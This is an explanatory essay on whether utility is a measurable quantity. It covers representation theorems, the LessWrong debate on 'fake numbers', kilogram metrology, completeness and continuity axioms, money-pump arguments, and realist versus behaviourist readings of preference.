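# Is Utility a Measurable Quantity or Only a Theoretical Construct?

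## What utility is, and the objection that it is a "fake number"

In decision theory and economics, utility is a number that represents how much an agent prefers an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, and philosophers use them to study what it means to choose rationally. People disagree about whether anyone has ever measured a utility the way a shopkeeper weighs a bag of flour, partly because they disagree about what counts as measuring.

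### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A commuter with a meeting at nine can take a taxi, which is expensive but certain to be on time, or a bus, which is cheap but sometimes late. The commuter ranks the three possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a cheap ride that arrives on time, an expensive ride that arrives on time, and a late arrival. This ranking is the commuter's preference ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a rough definition of preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Decision theorists usually also assume that the agent can compare any two options (completeness), and that someone who ranks the taxi above the bus and the bus above walking also ranks the taxi above walking (transitivity).

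Any numbers in the right order can represent the commuter's ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. This is ordinal utility, in which only the order of the numbers carries information. It is enough for choosing between certain outcomes. But the bus is a lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. Suppose one coin flip leads to outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Relabeling the top outcome 10 instead of 5 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second flip then averages 5 and looks better than the first.

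Choices under risk therefore need cardinal utility, in which comparisons of differences also carry information, as they do on a temperature scale. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to get it. Put the commuter's worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, and ask how reliable the bus would have to be before the commuter no longer cared which to take. If the answer is nine times in ten, the taxi ride gets a utility of 0.9, because that is the expected utility of such a bus: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0. In general, for a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

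EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

If roadworks cut the bus's chance of being on time to three in four, its expected utility is 0.75, and a commuter who maximizes expected utility pays for the taxi. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences over lotteries allow a utility function of this kind.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the end points were 1 and 5, the taxi would get 4.6, and nothing about the commuter would be different. Changing the zero point and unit in this way, from u to au + b with a above zero, is called a positive affine transformation. It preserves the ratios between differences, so on either scale the step from arriving late to the taxi is nine times the step from the taxi to a punctual bus. It does not preserve absolute amounts or comparisons between people. Two commuters might give identical answers about the bus even if the outcomes range from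 terrible to wonderful for one and only from quite bad to bad for the other.

All of this concerns decision utility, which observers infer from an agent's choices. In an older sense, used by Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and by economists through the nineteenth century, utility meant pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this experienced utility, meaning how good or bad an experience is for the one who has it. They illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives painful electric shocks. By the morning after a shock, the patient has forgotten it and is indifferent between the toasters, so the toasters have equal decision utility but very different experienced utility. A method could therefore measure one kind of utility perfectly and still miss the other.

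Two more terms come from computing. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, the reward function gives the program a number for what happens at each step. In genetic programming, which breeds programs over many generations, the fitness function scores each candidate program, and the scores determine which ones the process copies and varies.

### The objection

*True numbers and fake numbers* (cousin_it, 2014), a short post on the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, describes a trap for people who think of science as describing things mathematically. They come up with a quantity, discover interesting facts about it and use it to analyse real situations, but never measure it. The post calls this a "fake number", a quantity that people reason about in theory but nobody measures by agreed methods. Its example of a true number is mass, since we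 can measure the mass of a car and engineers use the result all the time. cousin_it considers utility a fake number, having often heard about the mathematical laws it must obey but never seen a concrete value used anywhere.

A quantity can have familiar units and still be open to the "fake number" objection. Consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and what the buyer did pay, is in dollars, just as prices are. Anyone can look up a price, but cousin_it thought that five economists asked for the surplus on a single cheeseburger would give five different indirect estimates.

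The commenter AlanCrowe used a story to explain why that number stays hidden. Alice would pay up to $100 for a widget, Carol can make one for $10, and they trade at $40, which leaves Alice $60 better off and Carol $30. When an economist asks for their private figures, both lie because they suspect she is spying for the other side, so she records the market price of $40 instead. Then Carol's machine burns down, and Alice buys a handmade widget for $100 from Bob, whose cost to make it was also $100. Nobody gains from that trade, yet the economist's figure has risen from $40 to $100. AlanCrowe considers it another kind of fake, and in some ways a worse one, to settle for an available number that does not track the one wanted. Anybody who uses a price or a survey score in place of a utility runs the same risk.

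The post and its author's comments give three tests for telling true numbers from fake ones. First, concrete values of the quantity should be in use, so that a search turns up many real measurements. Second, independent methods of measuring it should give the same result. Third, when two methods disagree, people should insist that one is wrong and look for the error, rather than call both valid. According to cousin_it, software "complexity" fails because its proposed measures do not agree to the third decimal place. The commenter lukeprog reasonably asked why a measurable quantity should need such precision, when different ways of measuring prices do not always agree to two decimals. The post sets no threshold for agreement, and it is hard to see how one threshold could suit every science.

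Mass does pass, though less cleanly than the post suggests. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, and laboratories can realize it by two independent methods. One uses a Kibble balance, which balances a weight against an electromagnetic force. The other in effect counts the atoms in a sphere of very pure silicon. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) compared results from ten institutes and found every one within about 40 micrograms of the common reference value, or 40 parts in a billion. The results varied no more than expected from the institutes' own error estimates.

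Metrologists also look for the error. After two comparisons showed too little agreement, the CCM, the international committee responsible for mass, used *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023) to ask laboratories to investigate the discrepancies directly. By the next comparison, the gap between the Canadian result, from a Kibble balance, and the German result, from silicon spheres, had shrunk from 50 micrograms to 28. Metrologists do not always find the error. One steel cylinder from the Chinese institute came out 195 micrograms away from the institute's other standard. Stock and colleagues could find no clear reason, and they and the institute agreed to withdraw it. In the meantime, laboratories use an agreed "consensus value", the third of which applies from 1 March 2026, according to *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented*, from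 the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures. So even mass involves some convention. But nobody in the field proposed that the steel cylinder had two equally valid masses, and the third test is meant to identify that attitude.

Agreement between methods can also mislead. One commenter argued that IQ must be a true number because the many kinds of IQ test mostly agree. Richard_Kennaway replied that nobody would use a test as an IQ test if it disagreed with the existing ones. Eugine_Nier answered that the same is true of weighing scales. Sniffnoy then pointed to reports of tests whose designers had tried to avoid the usual positive correlations but found them anyway. Such reports are the most useful evidence, because agreement supports the existence of a common quantity only when the methods could realistically have disagreed. Psychologists use the term "convergent validity"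 for agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing.

### What the author conceded

In the thread cousin_it gave ground on several points, and the objection is better for it.

The commenter asr observed that only differences in voltage are measurable, while the absolute voltage at a point is a mathematical fiction, and asked whether the line between real and fake was really so sharp. cousin_it allowed that it might be blurry, but not for that reason. Having to choose a scale does not make a number fake: mass comes in kilograms or pounds, temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The trouble with a fake number is that nobody would know how to measure it even with a scale in hand. This disposes of a cheap version of the complaint against utility, that its zero and unit are arbitrary. cousin_it even corrected a commenter who had treated utility as a bare ordering, pointing out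 that preferences over lotteries fix the relative sizes of the intervals. (Only among ideal agents, came the retort from fubarobfusco, "not among apes".)

A true number also doesn't have to be directly observable. The mass of the moon was cousin_it's own example of a true number that people observe only indirectly.

In a comment exchange under *True numbers and fake numbers*, cousin_it made a more important concession to Kurros. Kurros argued that we measure a car's mass by collecting data, fitting Newtonian mechanics to them, and reading off the mass parameter, and that most of the post's fake numbers seemed definable in the same way. cousin_it agreed and suggested that a true number is "a model parameter that fits the observed data well". Under that definition, utility is not inherently fake. If a utility function fitted a person's choices well, its parameters would be true numbers, and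 experiments can settle whether any such function does.

cousin_it also dropped the idea that one could first find out which quantities exist and only then ask how to measure them. Shmi had objected that agreement between procedures is the only way to tell that a quantity exists, and cousin_it accepted this. To ChristianKl, who cared mainly about whether a number is cheap to collect and predicts something useful, cousin_it explained that the concern was with building blocks for later research, and that "hard" and "soft" might have been better labels than "true" and "fake". The new labels do fit the tests better, since methods can agree more or less closely.

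cousin_it did not concede on self-report. When one commenter claimed to have weightings for outcomes in their head that were as real as survey results, cousin_it replied that survey results are fake numbers too.

### Four questions in one word

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from people answering different questions. Someone who calls utility "fake" may mean that it isn't well defined, that nobody observes it directly, that nobody can infer it reliably from what they do observe, or that it doesn't exist in the agent as something that helps cause the agent's choices. Here, "well defined" means that the definition settles which number an outcome gets once somebody has fixed the scale.

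According to Anatoly_Vorobey, fake numbers arise when people start with a quality for which they can compare some pairs of things but not others, and then force everything onto a single line. Someone with no firm view on whether eating ice cream is better than solving a crossword ends up with a utility for each, one higher than the other. The new ranking doesn't contradict any of the person's earlier judgements, so it is easy to forget that it came from assigning the numbers. If utilities arise this way, better instruments will not help, because for some pairs of outcomes there was no comparison to measure.

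A quantity can be well defined and easy to observe and still fail the tests. Lumifer gave the example of inflation. "Change in prices" is too vague to have a value, but a particular consumer price index is the number produced by a fixed monthly procedure. cousin_it would not count the index as true, because it comes from a single method and no other method agrees with it. It is also easy to define a useless quantity. The commenter sixes_and_sevens invented the "Woowah" of a sample, the logarithm of its mean minus its lowest value, which is easy to calculate but uninformative.

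The same commenter ran a poll on which quantities are fake, and two of the items show how much the answers to the four questions can differ. The centre of mass of an object has a strict definition, and anyone who knows how the mass is distributed can calculate it. Only one voter called it fake. Yet the centre of mass of a ring lies in the hole. Dancers talk about their centre as if it were a part of the body, and sixes_and_sevens had found them surprised to learn that it can lie outside the body. The centre of mass is well defined and can be reliably inferred, but it need not correspond to any component of the object. Utility might likewise summarise somebody's choices exactly without corresponding to anything inside the person.

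Carrying capacity, the largest population that an environment can sustain, did worst in the poll. Nobody can observe it directly. It is a model parameter that describes what the population would do in one specific, probably counterfactual situation. Sixes_and_sevens doubted that it has a single true value but still held that the term is about something important and meaningful. Food and space do run out, whatever the model. Utility might be like carrying capacity. People may really want some things much more than others even if no single number captures how much.

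Whether utility could exist in the agent depends on what a preference is. In the "revealed preference" tradition, popular among economists, a preference is a pattern of choice or a disposition to choose, and the utility function describes nothing beyond that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On their view, we can ask whether the numbers describe that judgement correctly.

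*Against utility functions*, another LessWrong post, objects more to how people use utility functions than to how utility is measured. It argues that in human ethics a utility function is at best an occasionally useful metaphor, and that people who believe they know their own reason worse as a result. One commenter there proposed keeping the term for computer programs. Squark similarly suggested that the fake-number post's objection perhaps applies only to human utility, since AI researchers must have written many programs around a specific, well-defined utility function. Nornagest added that the corresponding object in reinforcement learning is usually called a reward function, and that the fitness function in genetic programming is related. A programmer can certainly read such numbers off a screen, but that doesn't show whether they are the program's utilities in any of the senses above.

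## What the representation theorems prove about measuring utility

By the end of the thread, cousin_it was willing to call a number true if it is a model parameter that fits the data well. Whether utility could be such a parameter depends partly on mathematics. A representation theorem proves that preferences obeying certain axioms maximize some function. It shows which preferences a utility function can fit and how freely its numbers can be chosen.

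### Why economists kept only the order

Marshall, Walras, Edgeworth and most other early economists regarded utility as a quantity they could in theory measure if they had enough facts. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto abandoned this view and worked with a scale of preferences instead. Hicks and Allen (1934) explain in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* that if we know how much utility a shopper gets from every basket of goods, we can work out which baskets the shopper prefers, but we cannot work out the amounts of utility from the preferences. Five baskets in rising order of preference could carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and nothing the shopper does would favour one series over another.

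The gaps between the numbers are therefore arbitrary. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 every step adds the same amount, while in 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 each step adds more than the last. So there is no fact about whether each further cup of coffee adds less utility than the one before, although economists had relied on this principle of diminishing marginal utility for decades. Hicks and Allen replaced it with a principle about the marginal rate of substitution, such as the amount of tea that would just compensate the shopper for losing a little coffee. Renumbering the baskets multiplies the marginal utilities of tea and coffee by the same factor, so their ratio, which is this rate, stays the same.

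The argument concerns baskets that the shopper is certain to get. Hicks, who wrote this part of the joint work, expected the new ordinal approach to be useful in the theory of risk. By studying risk, economists later recovered some of the information they had discarded.

### How lotteries bring back the gaps

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found a method of measuring utility in 1926. It needs a proposition that the agent does not care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral", and that the agent considers as likely to be true as false. The proposition that a coin will land heads usually works. We can check that the agent considers it equally likely to be true or false by offering two bets, one that gives a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, and one that does the reverse. An agent who prefers the good prize but is indifferent between the bets must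 think heads and tails equally likely.

Now suppose that the agent is indifferent between two bets on the coin. One gives outcome ω₁ on heads and ω₄ on tails, and the other gives ω₂ on heads and ω₃ on tails. Then

½u(ω₁) + ½u(ω₄) = ½u(ω₂) + ½u(ω₃).

The halves cancel, and, as MacBride and Marion (2023) show in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, rearranging gives

u(ω₁) − u(ω₂) = u(ω₃) − u(ω₄).

For example, a contestant might be indifferent between a bicycle and a coin flip for either a piano or a radio. The difference in utility between the radio and the bicycle then equals the difference between the bicycle and the piano. With enough such equalities, Ramsey could construct a utility scale.

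Ramsey also listed axioms. According to Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, their purpose is to characterize the preferences to which the measuring process applies. Ramsey left the theorem unfinished and compared completing it to working out "to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two" (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*).

Few economists noticed. *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis* (Moscati, 2013) traces the modern notion of cardinal utility to a different discussion, which Pareto began, about whether people can rank changes from one combination of goods to another as well as the combinations themselves. Expected utility had few supporters among economists by the early 1940s, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*. It began to regain support after 1944, when von Neumann and Morgenstern published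 their version.

### The axioms and the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries with stated probabilities, so they did not have to work out the agent's beliefs as well. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y if the agent strictly prefers X, and pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and otherwise Z. The four axioms begin with the two already assumed for the commuter's ranking:

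- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing the same thing into two lotteries does not change which is better. If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it still decides the matter. If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

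For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, the theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Any other function with this property has the form au + b, with a above zero.

The proof builds the scale the way the commuter placed the taxi, by comparing an outcome B with a gamble that gives the best outcome C with probability p and otherwise the worst outcome A. Independence makes the gamble better as p rises, and continuity guarantees a point of indifference between preferring B and preferring the gamble. So exactly one probability makes the agent indifferent, and that probability becomes u(B). Independence then lets us replace any outcome inside a lottery with the gamble that matches it. Every lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of getting C, and that chance is the lottery's expected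 utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern reversed the older direction of argument by starting with preferences and deriving the utility function from them. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli had assumed that everybody's utility for wealth is its logarithm and derived from this how people should gamble. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, a survey for philosophers, points out that the newer method has the advantage of not requiring people to know their precise utilities through introspection, which they may be unable to do.

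### A worked scale and its cross-checks

Suppose the contestant can win nothing (A), a radio (D), a bicycle (B) or a piano (C). We set u(A) = 0 and u(C) = 1. The contestant is indifferent between the bicycle and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the piano and a 0.3 chance of nothing, so u(B) = 0.7. The contestant is also indifferent between the radio and the same kind of gamble with a 0.4 chance of the piano, so u(D) = 0.4.

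To check these utilities without the piano, we can ask the contestant what chance of the bicycle, otherwise nothing, is as good as the radio. A chance q of the bicycle has an expected utility of 0.7q, so the theory predicts indifference at q = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. If the contestant requires a chance of 0.8, the radio's utility comes out as 0.56 instead of 0.4. Choosing a different zero or unit can't remove the discrepancy, because both measurements used the same ones. Either an answer was careless or the contestant's preferences violate an axiom. Ramsey's coin provides another check. A flip between the radio and the piano has an expected utility of (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, so the contestant should be indifferent between the flip and the bicycle.

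*Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar calculation to argue that utilities add information even if we can define them only by asking about gambles and use them only to choose between gambles. Answers about some gambles restrict the answers to others. Someone might be indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1/500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. That person should then be indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of being a whale. The person was never asked about that trade, and a different answer would count against the theory.

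So utility in this sense can fail a test, contrary to the "fake number" objection. But all of these checks use gambles, so they are more like weighing the same objects in different combinations on one balance than comparing two independent methods, such as a Kibble balance and a silicon sphere. If people like or dislike gambling itself, every measurement could be off in a similar way.

The checks also rule out most of the freedom that Hicks and Allen found. Squaring the contestant's utilities gives 0, 0.16, 0.49 and 1, which keeps the order. But the coin flip between the radio and the piano then averages 0.58, more than the bicycle's 0.49, although the contestant did not prefer the flip. A theorist could keep the squares only by replacing the probability-weighted average with another rule.

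### What a change of scale preserves

The only things left to choose are the scale's zero and unit. Here are the contestant's utilities on the original scale and on a second one, 20u − 10, which runs from −10 to 10.

| Statement | On scale u | On scale 20u − 10 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle ranks above the radio | 0.7 > 0.4 | 4 > −2 | Yes |
| The bicycle is halfway between the radio and the piano | 0.7 = (0.4 + 1)/2 | 4 = (−2 + 10)/2 | Yes |
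| The step from nothing to the bicycle is 1.75 times the step from nothing to the radio | 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 | 14/8 = 1.75 | Yes |
| The bicycle has 1.75 times the utility of the radio | 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 | 4/(−2) = −2 | No |
| The radio has positive utility | 0.4 > 0 | −2 < 0 | No |

Temperature works the same way. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The rise from 20 to 40 is twice the rise from 10 to 20 on either scale (20/10 in Celsius, 36/18 in Fahrenheit). But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, since 68 is only 1.36 times 50. Rescaling leaves ratios of differences unchanged because subtraction removes b and division removes a, whereas b remains in both the numerator and denominator of a ratio of two utilities.

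Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility to temperature in a passage that Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. At first, scientists could rescale temperature in any way that gave hotter things higher numbers, but thermometry then restricted them to linear changes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought utility was in a similar position. Physicists later found an absolute zero, which makes ratios of temperatures meaningful, but the theorem provides no comparable zero for utility.

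Comparisons between people fail because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a hike and Ben prefers the hike. If each person's favourite counts as 1 and the other plan as 0, the two plans tie with a total of 1 each. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten, which the theorem permits, makes the hike win by 10 to 1, though neither person's preferences have changed. Greaves notes that a sum of such utilities across people is not well defined without a way to compare their units. The theorem cannot provide one because it deals with only one agent's preferences at a time.

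### Whether this is the old "measurable utility"

When the theorem appeared, many economists took it as a return to the utility that Pareto had rejected. Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, lists Milton Friedman, Leonard Savage and Jacob Marschak among its early supporters and says Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic. The dispute was partly over what "measurable" meant. Armen Alchian's *The Meaning of Utility Measurement* (1953) treated measuring utility as assigning numbers that predict choices, without claiming that the numbers measure an amount of satisfaction. Daniel Ellsberg's *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954) argued that the old and new utilities come from different operations and need not agree. Shubik (1966) was still trying to clear up the confusion in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*.

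An example from *Pinpointing Utility* shows how utilities inferred from choices can differ from how much you value the outcomes. A gamble gives a 60% chance of doubling your remaining lifespan and otherwise kills you. Suppose you refuse it, although you value every year of life equally. If death has utility 0 and your present remaining lifespan has utility 1, your refusal implies that the doubled lifespan has a utility below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. On this scale, the extra years are worth less than two-thirds as much as the years you already expect. An economist of Marshall's generation could object that the years are worth the same and you simply dislike the risk. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition, there is no separate amount of value that the scale could get wrong, because they "practically defined" utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is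 legitimate".

The same disagreement came up in ethics. In the 1950s John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, the overall good is a sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and presented this as a defence of utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that nobody had shown these utilities to be the same as well-being. The two might give the same ranking of outcomes but differ in how much better one outcome is than another.

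Greaves replies that the objection assumes differences in well-being already had definite sizes. Ordinary talk settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not whether "twice as big" means twice the side length or twice the volume. A cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide only in the first sense. Even mass, cousin_it's example of a true number, had this problem. Special relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and neither fits everything Newtonians said about "mass", so there may be no fact about which one they meant. Physicists chose a definition, and Greaves thinks Harsanyi could likewise choose the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and still be talking about well-being.

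The older notion of utility is only partly definite. We say that a hundred dollars helps a poor person more than it would help the same person when comfortably off, which makes sense only if gaps in utility can be compared. But this is true whether utility rises with the logarithm of wealth or with its square root. Greaves looks for other ways to fix the gaps, such as counting the distinct levels of happiness between two states or finding a quantity in the brain on which happiness depends. No one has established that either exists in a usable form, and neither is guaranteed to reflect how much a change matters. Greaves's conclusion is tentative, and a good enough discovery about the brain could reopen the question. Until then, the objection that the new scale doesn't measure real utility is weak, though the scale's defenders must admit that it is partly a stipulation.

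Greaves also considers the operationalist demand that every meaningful concept have its own measuring procedure, which is much like cousin_it's original complaint. This demand is too strong because it would also rule out mass. In Newtonian mechanics, mass cannot be measured without also relying on force or an inertial frame. Utility similarly depends on the rest of its theory, since the probability of 0.7 measures the bicycle's utility only if the contestant's preferences satisfy the axioms.

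### Whether preferences have to obey the axioms

Completeness forbids what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls preferential gaps, cases where you neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. Suppose you have no strict preference between two pots of ten dollars. Adding a dollar to either pot would make you prefer it, which shows that you were indifferent. Now suppose you have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer it, and if it doesn't, you have a preferential gap. You might still have to choose one, so the fact that everyone has to choose something doesn't make completeness trivial.

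A gap in the contestant's preferences would prevent us from assigning the bicycle a single utility. The contestant might prefer the bicycle to any chance of the piano below 0.6, prefer the gamble above 0.8, and have no preference in between. An interviewer who insists on one number can get one, but it will be an artefact of the interview. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that without completeness there is still a function that respects all of the agent's strict preferences. However, it also ranks pairs that the agent does not rank, and it is no longer unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Aumann's result puts Anatoly_Vorobey's worry about ice cream and crosswords in mathematical form.

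Continuity fails for anyone who puts one good absolutely above another. Imagine a person who would sacrifice any number of chickens to save a grandmother. Let X be the outcome in which the grandmother and a chicken both live, Y the one in which only the grandmother lives, and Z the one in which the grandmother dies. The person ranks them X ≻ Y ≻ Z. Continuity requires that some risk to the grandmother, perhaps one in a trillion, be worth taking to save the chicken. If the person refuses every such risk, and we set the utility of X at 1 and Z at 0, then the utility of Y must be at least as high as every number below 1 but lower than 1 itself, and no real number meets both conditions. Two numbers, one for grandmothers and one for chickens, would still describe the person's preferences fully if the grandmother number always took priority.

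Few people refuse every risk to life, however small, for the sake of a minor benefit. Someone who drives their grandmother to the shops to buy chicken feed accepts a small risk to her life for the sake of the chickens. But no finite series of refusals in an experiment could refute continuity, because the person might still accept a smaller risk than any they were offered. It is better to treat continuity as a simplifying assumption than as a finding about preferences.

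### Money pumps

Another defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be made to lose money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, starts with A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic then has A again but is $60 poorer.

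An academic who knows the dean's plans can avoid the loss. Once holding B, the academic would pay to return to A, so going from C to B means ending up with A minus the bribes. The academic prefers C to that and so stops at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small fee, with no further offers. If the academic declines, the dean offers B, and if the academic declines that too, C. Someone who refuses all three keeps A for free. But the academic foresees choosing C over A at the last offer, and therefore choosing B over C at the second. The choice at the start is then between B and A minus the fee. Since the academic prefers A to B by more than the fee, foresight leads the academic to pay it.

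Gustafsson finds arguments of this sort compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity finds only one that is "almost a money-pump argument".

Thornley attacks the argument for completeness. In that argument, someone with a gap between the egg and the album starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person has lost a dollar. Thornley points out that nothing forces the person to make both swaps. They can adopt a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one they already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, they keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never requires acting against a preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the person knows which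 trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's policy violates this assumption, because whether to accept the egg alone depends on what the person turned down earlier. Gustafsson argues that following plans in this way has its own problems. Someone who refuses to trade the album for the egg might take either if offered the same choice without that history, so the refusal need not mean that they have come to prefer the album. If they would take either, no single utility for the album fits both situations, yet they lose no money.

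Thornley disputes a claim common in AI safety, that theorems show any agent must either maximize expected utility or risk ending up worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about such losses, and Thornley finds no other theorem that establishes the claim. Money-pump arguments do concern these losses, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they lose their support if completeness is rejected.

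Even a perfect money-pump argument would show only that rational preferences obey the axioms. People can be irrational, and they face little pressure to improve because exploiters who offer the right trades in the right order are rare. Fishburn observes that many theorems in utility theory show what follows from an assumed structure of preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows how to measure utility if someone's preferences have the required structure, but not that anyone's do. It also doesn't show how far the numbers can be trusted when preferences fit the axioms only roughly, which is the best anyone could expect of real people. Experimenters began testing the fit in the 1950s with some confidence, but by the mid-1970s, according to Moscati's *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (2017), scepticism had set in about both the theory and the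 utilities measured with it.

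## Whether the number describes something real in the agent

Suppose the contestant's preferences satisfy every axiom and give the bicycle a utility of 0.7. The realist reading is that a utility function describes a real feature of the agent that helps explain the agent's choices, such as how strongly the contestant wants a bicycle. The as-if reading is that it only summarizes or predicts choices and doesn't describe anything inside the agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is compatible with both readings.

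### The as-if reading

The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage gave a classic statement of the as-if reading in 1948. They claimed only that in certain decisions people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", not that people consciously do so. Similarly, they argued, we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, even if the player has never seen them. So it did not matter to Friedman and Savage whether people reported such calculations, or whether psychologists could find any sign of them.

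Ten years earlier, Paul Samuelson had tried to eliminate utility from consumer theory by starting with what people buy. A consistent shopper who buys bread and cheese when she could have afforded fish does not buy fish when she can afford the bread and cheese. Later economists proved that anyone whose choices meet suitable consistency conditions chooses as if from a preference ordering. This approach became the revealed preference tradition.

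Nobody finds a complete and consistent ranking of every possible lottery in their own head. Someone who thinks people only choose as if they had utilities, because nobody multiplies and adds before choosing, should probably think the same about these preferences.

A more recent defence is based on decision theory's breadth rather than on distrust of the mind. Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that people choose out of habit, after long deliberation, on impulse or from a sense of obligation. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. The same theory can cover all of these cases if it requires only consistent choices and treats whatever produces them as a black box, whereas a theory about desires would apply to fewer agents.

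Thoma also doubts that utilities are the desires we mention in everyday explanations. We say someone picks up a mug because they want coffee. But decision theory assigns utilities to outcomes described in every detail that matters to the choice, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when you are not running late, with enough left for your flatmate. Hardly anyone has a separate attitude to each such outcome before reaching for the mug. Thoma thinks we can still infer everyday desires from the pattern of many detailed preferences. If you skip coffee only when the pot is nearly empty, you probably care about your flatmate. This inference doesn't require every preference in the pattern to be a state of mind.

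This position allows some psychology, since Thoma accepts that theorists must describe the options as the agent sees them. For example, someone who drinks tea from a mug they thought held coffee has not revealed a preference for tea. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) considers three strategies for rehabilitating revealed preference and rejects all of them, so the dispute among philosophers continues.

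### The realist reading

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences with electrons. Nobody sees an electron, only traces such as the droplets along its path through a cloud chamber, yet few people doubt that electrons exist. Dietrich and List are replying to the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 that only choices should count as evidence in economics, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory.

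According to Dietrich and List, this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the people who used them. Likewise, an economist could accept only choices as evidence and still believe that they reveal the preferences that caused them.

Dietrich and List argue that we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs exist, because our best theories of decision-making contain functions that play those roles. They treat economics as a normal science, and in any normal science we provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theory needs in order to be true, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theory. By a preference, they mean a state that motivates the agent's actions. They allow that the theory may simplify this state, much as a physical theory simplifies a volcano.

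In an example from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one, but takes the small one when there is no large apple. No ranking of the three apples fits both choices. The guest might have preferences that depend on what else is in the bowl, might be following a rule of politeness, or might want the host's approval. These explanations can predict the same choices at the table but different answers in an honest interview or different actions in a new situation. Dietrich and List conclude that one of these hypotheses can be correct even if the choices seen so far do not show which.

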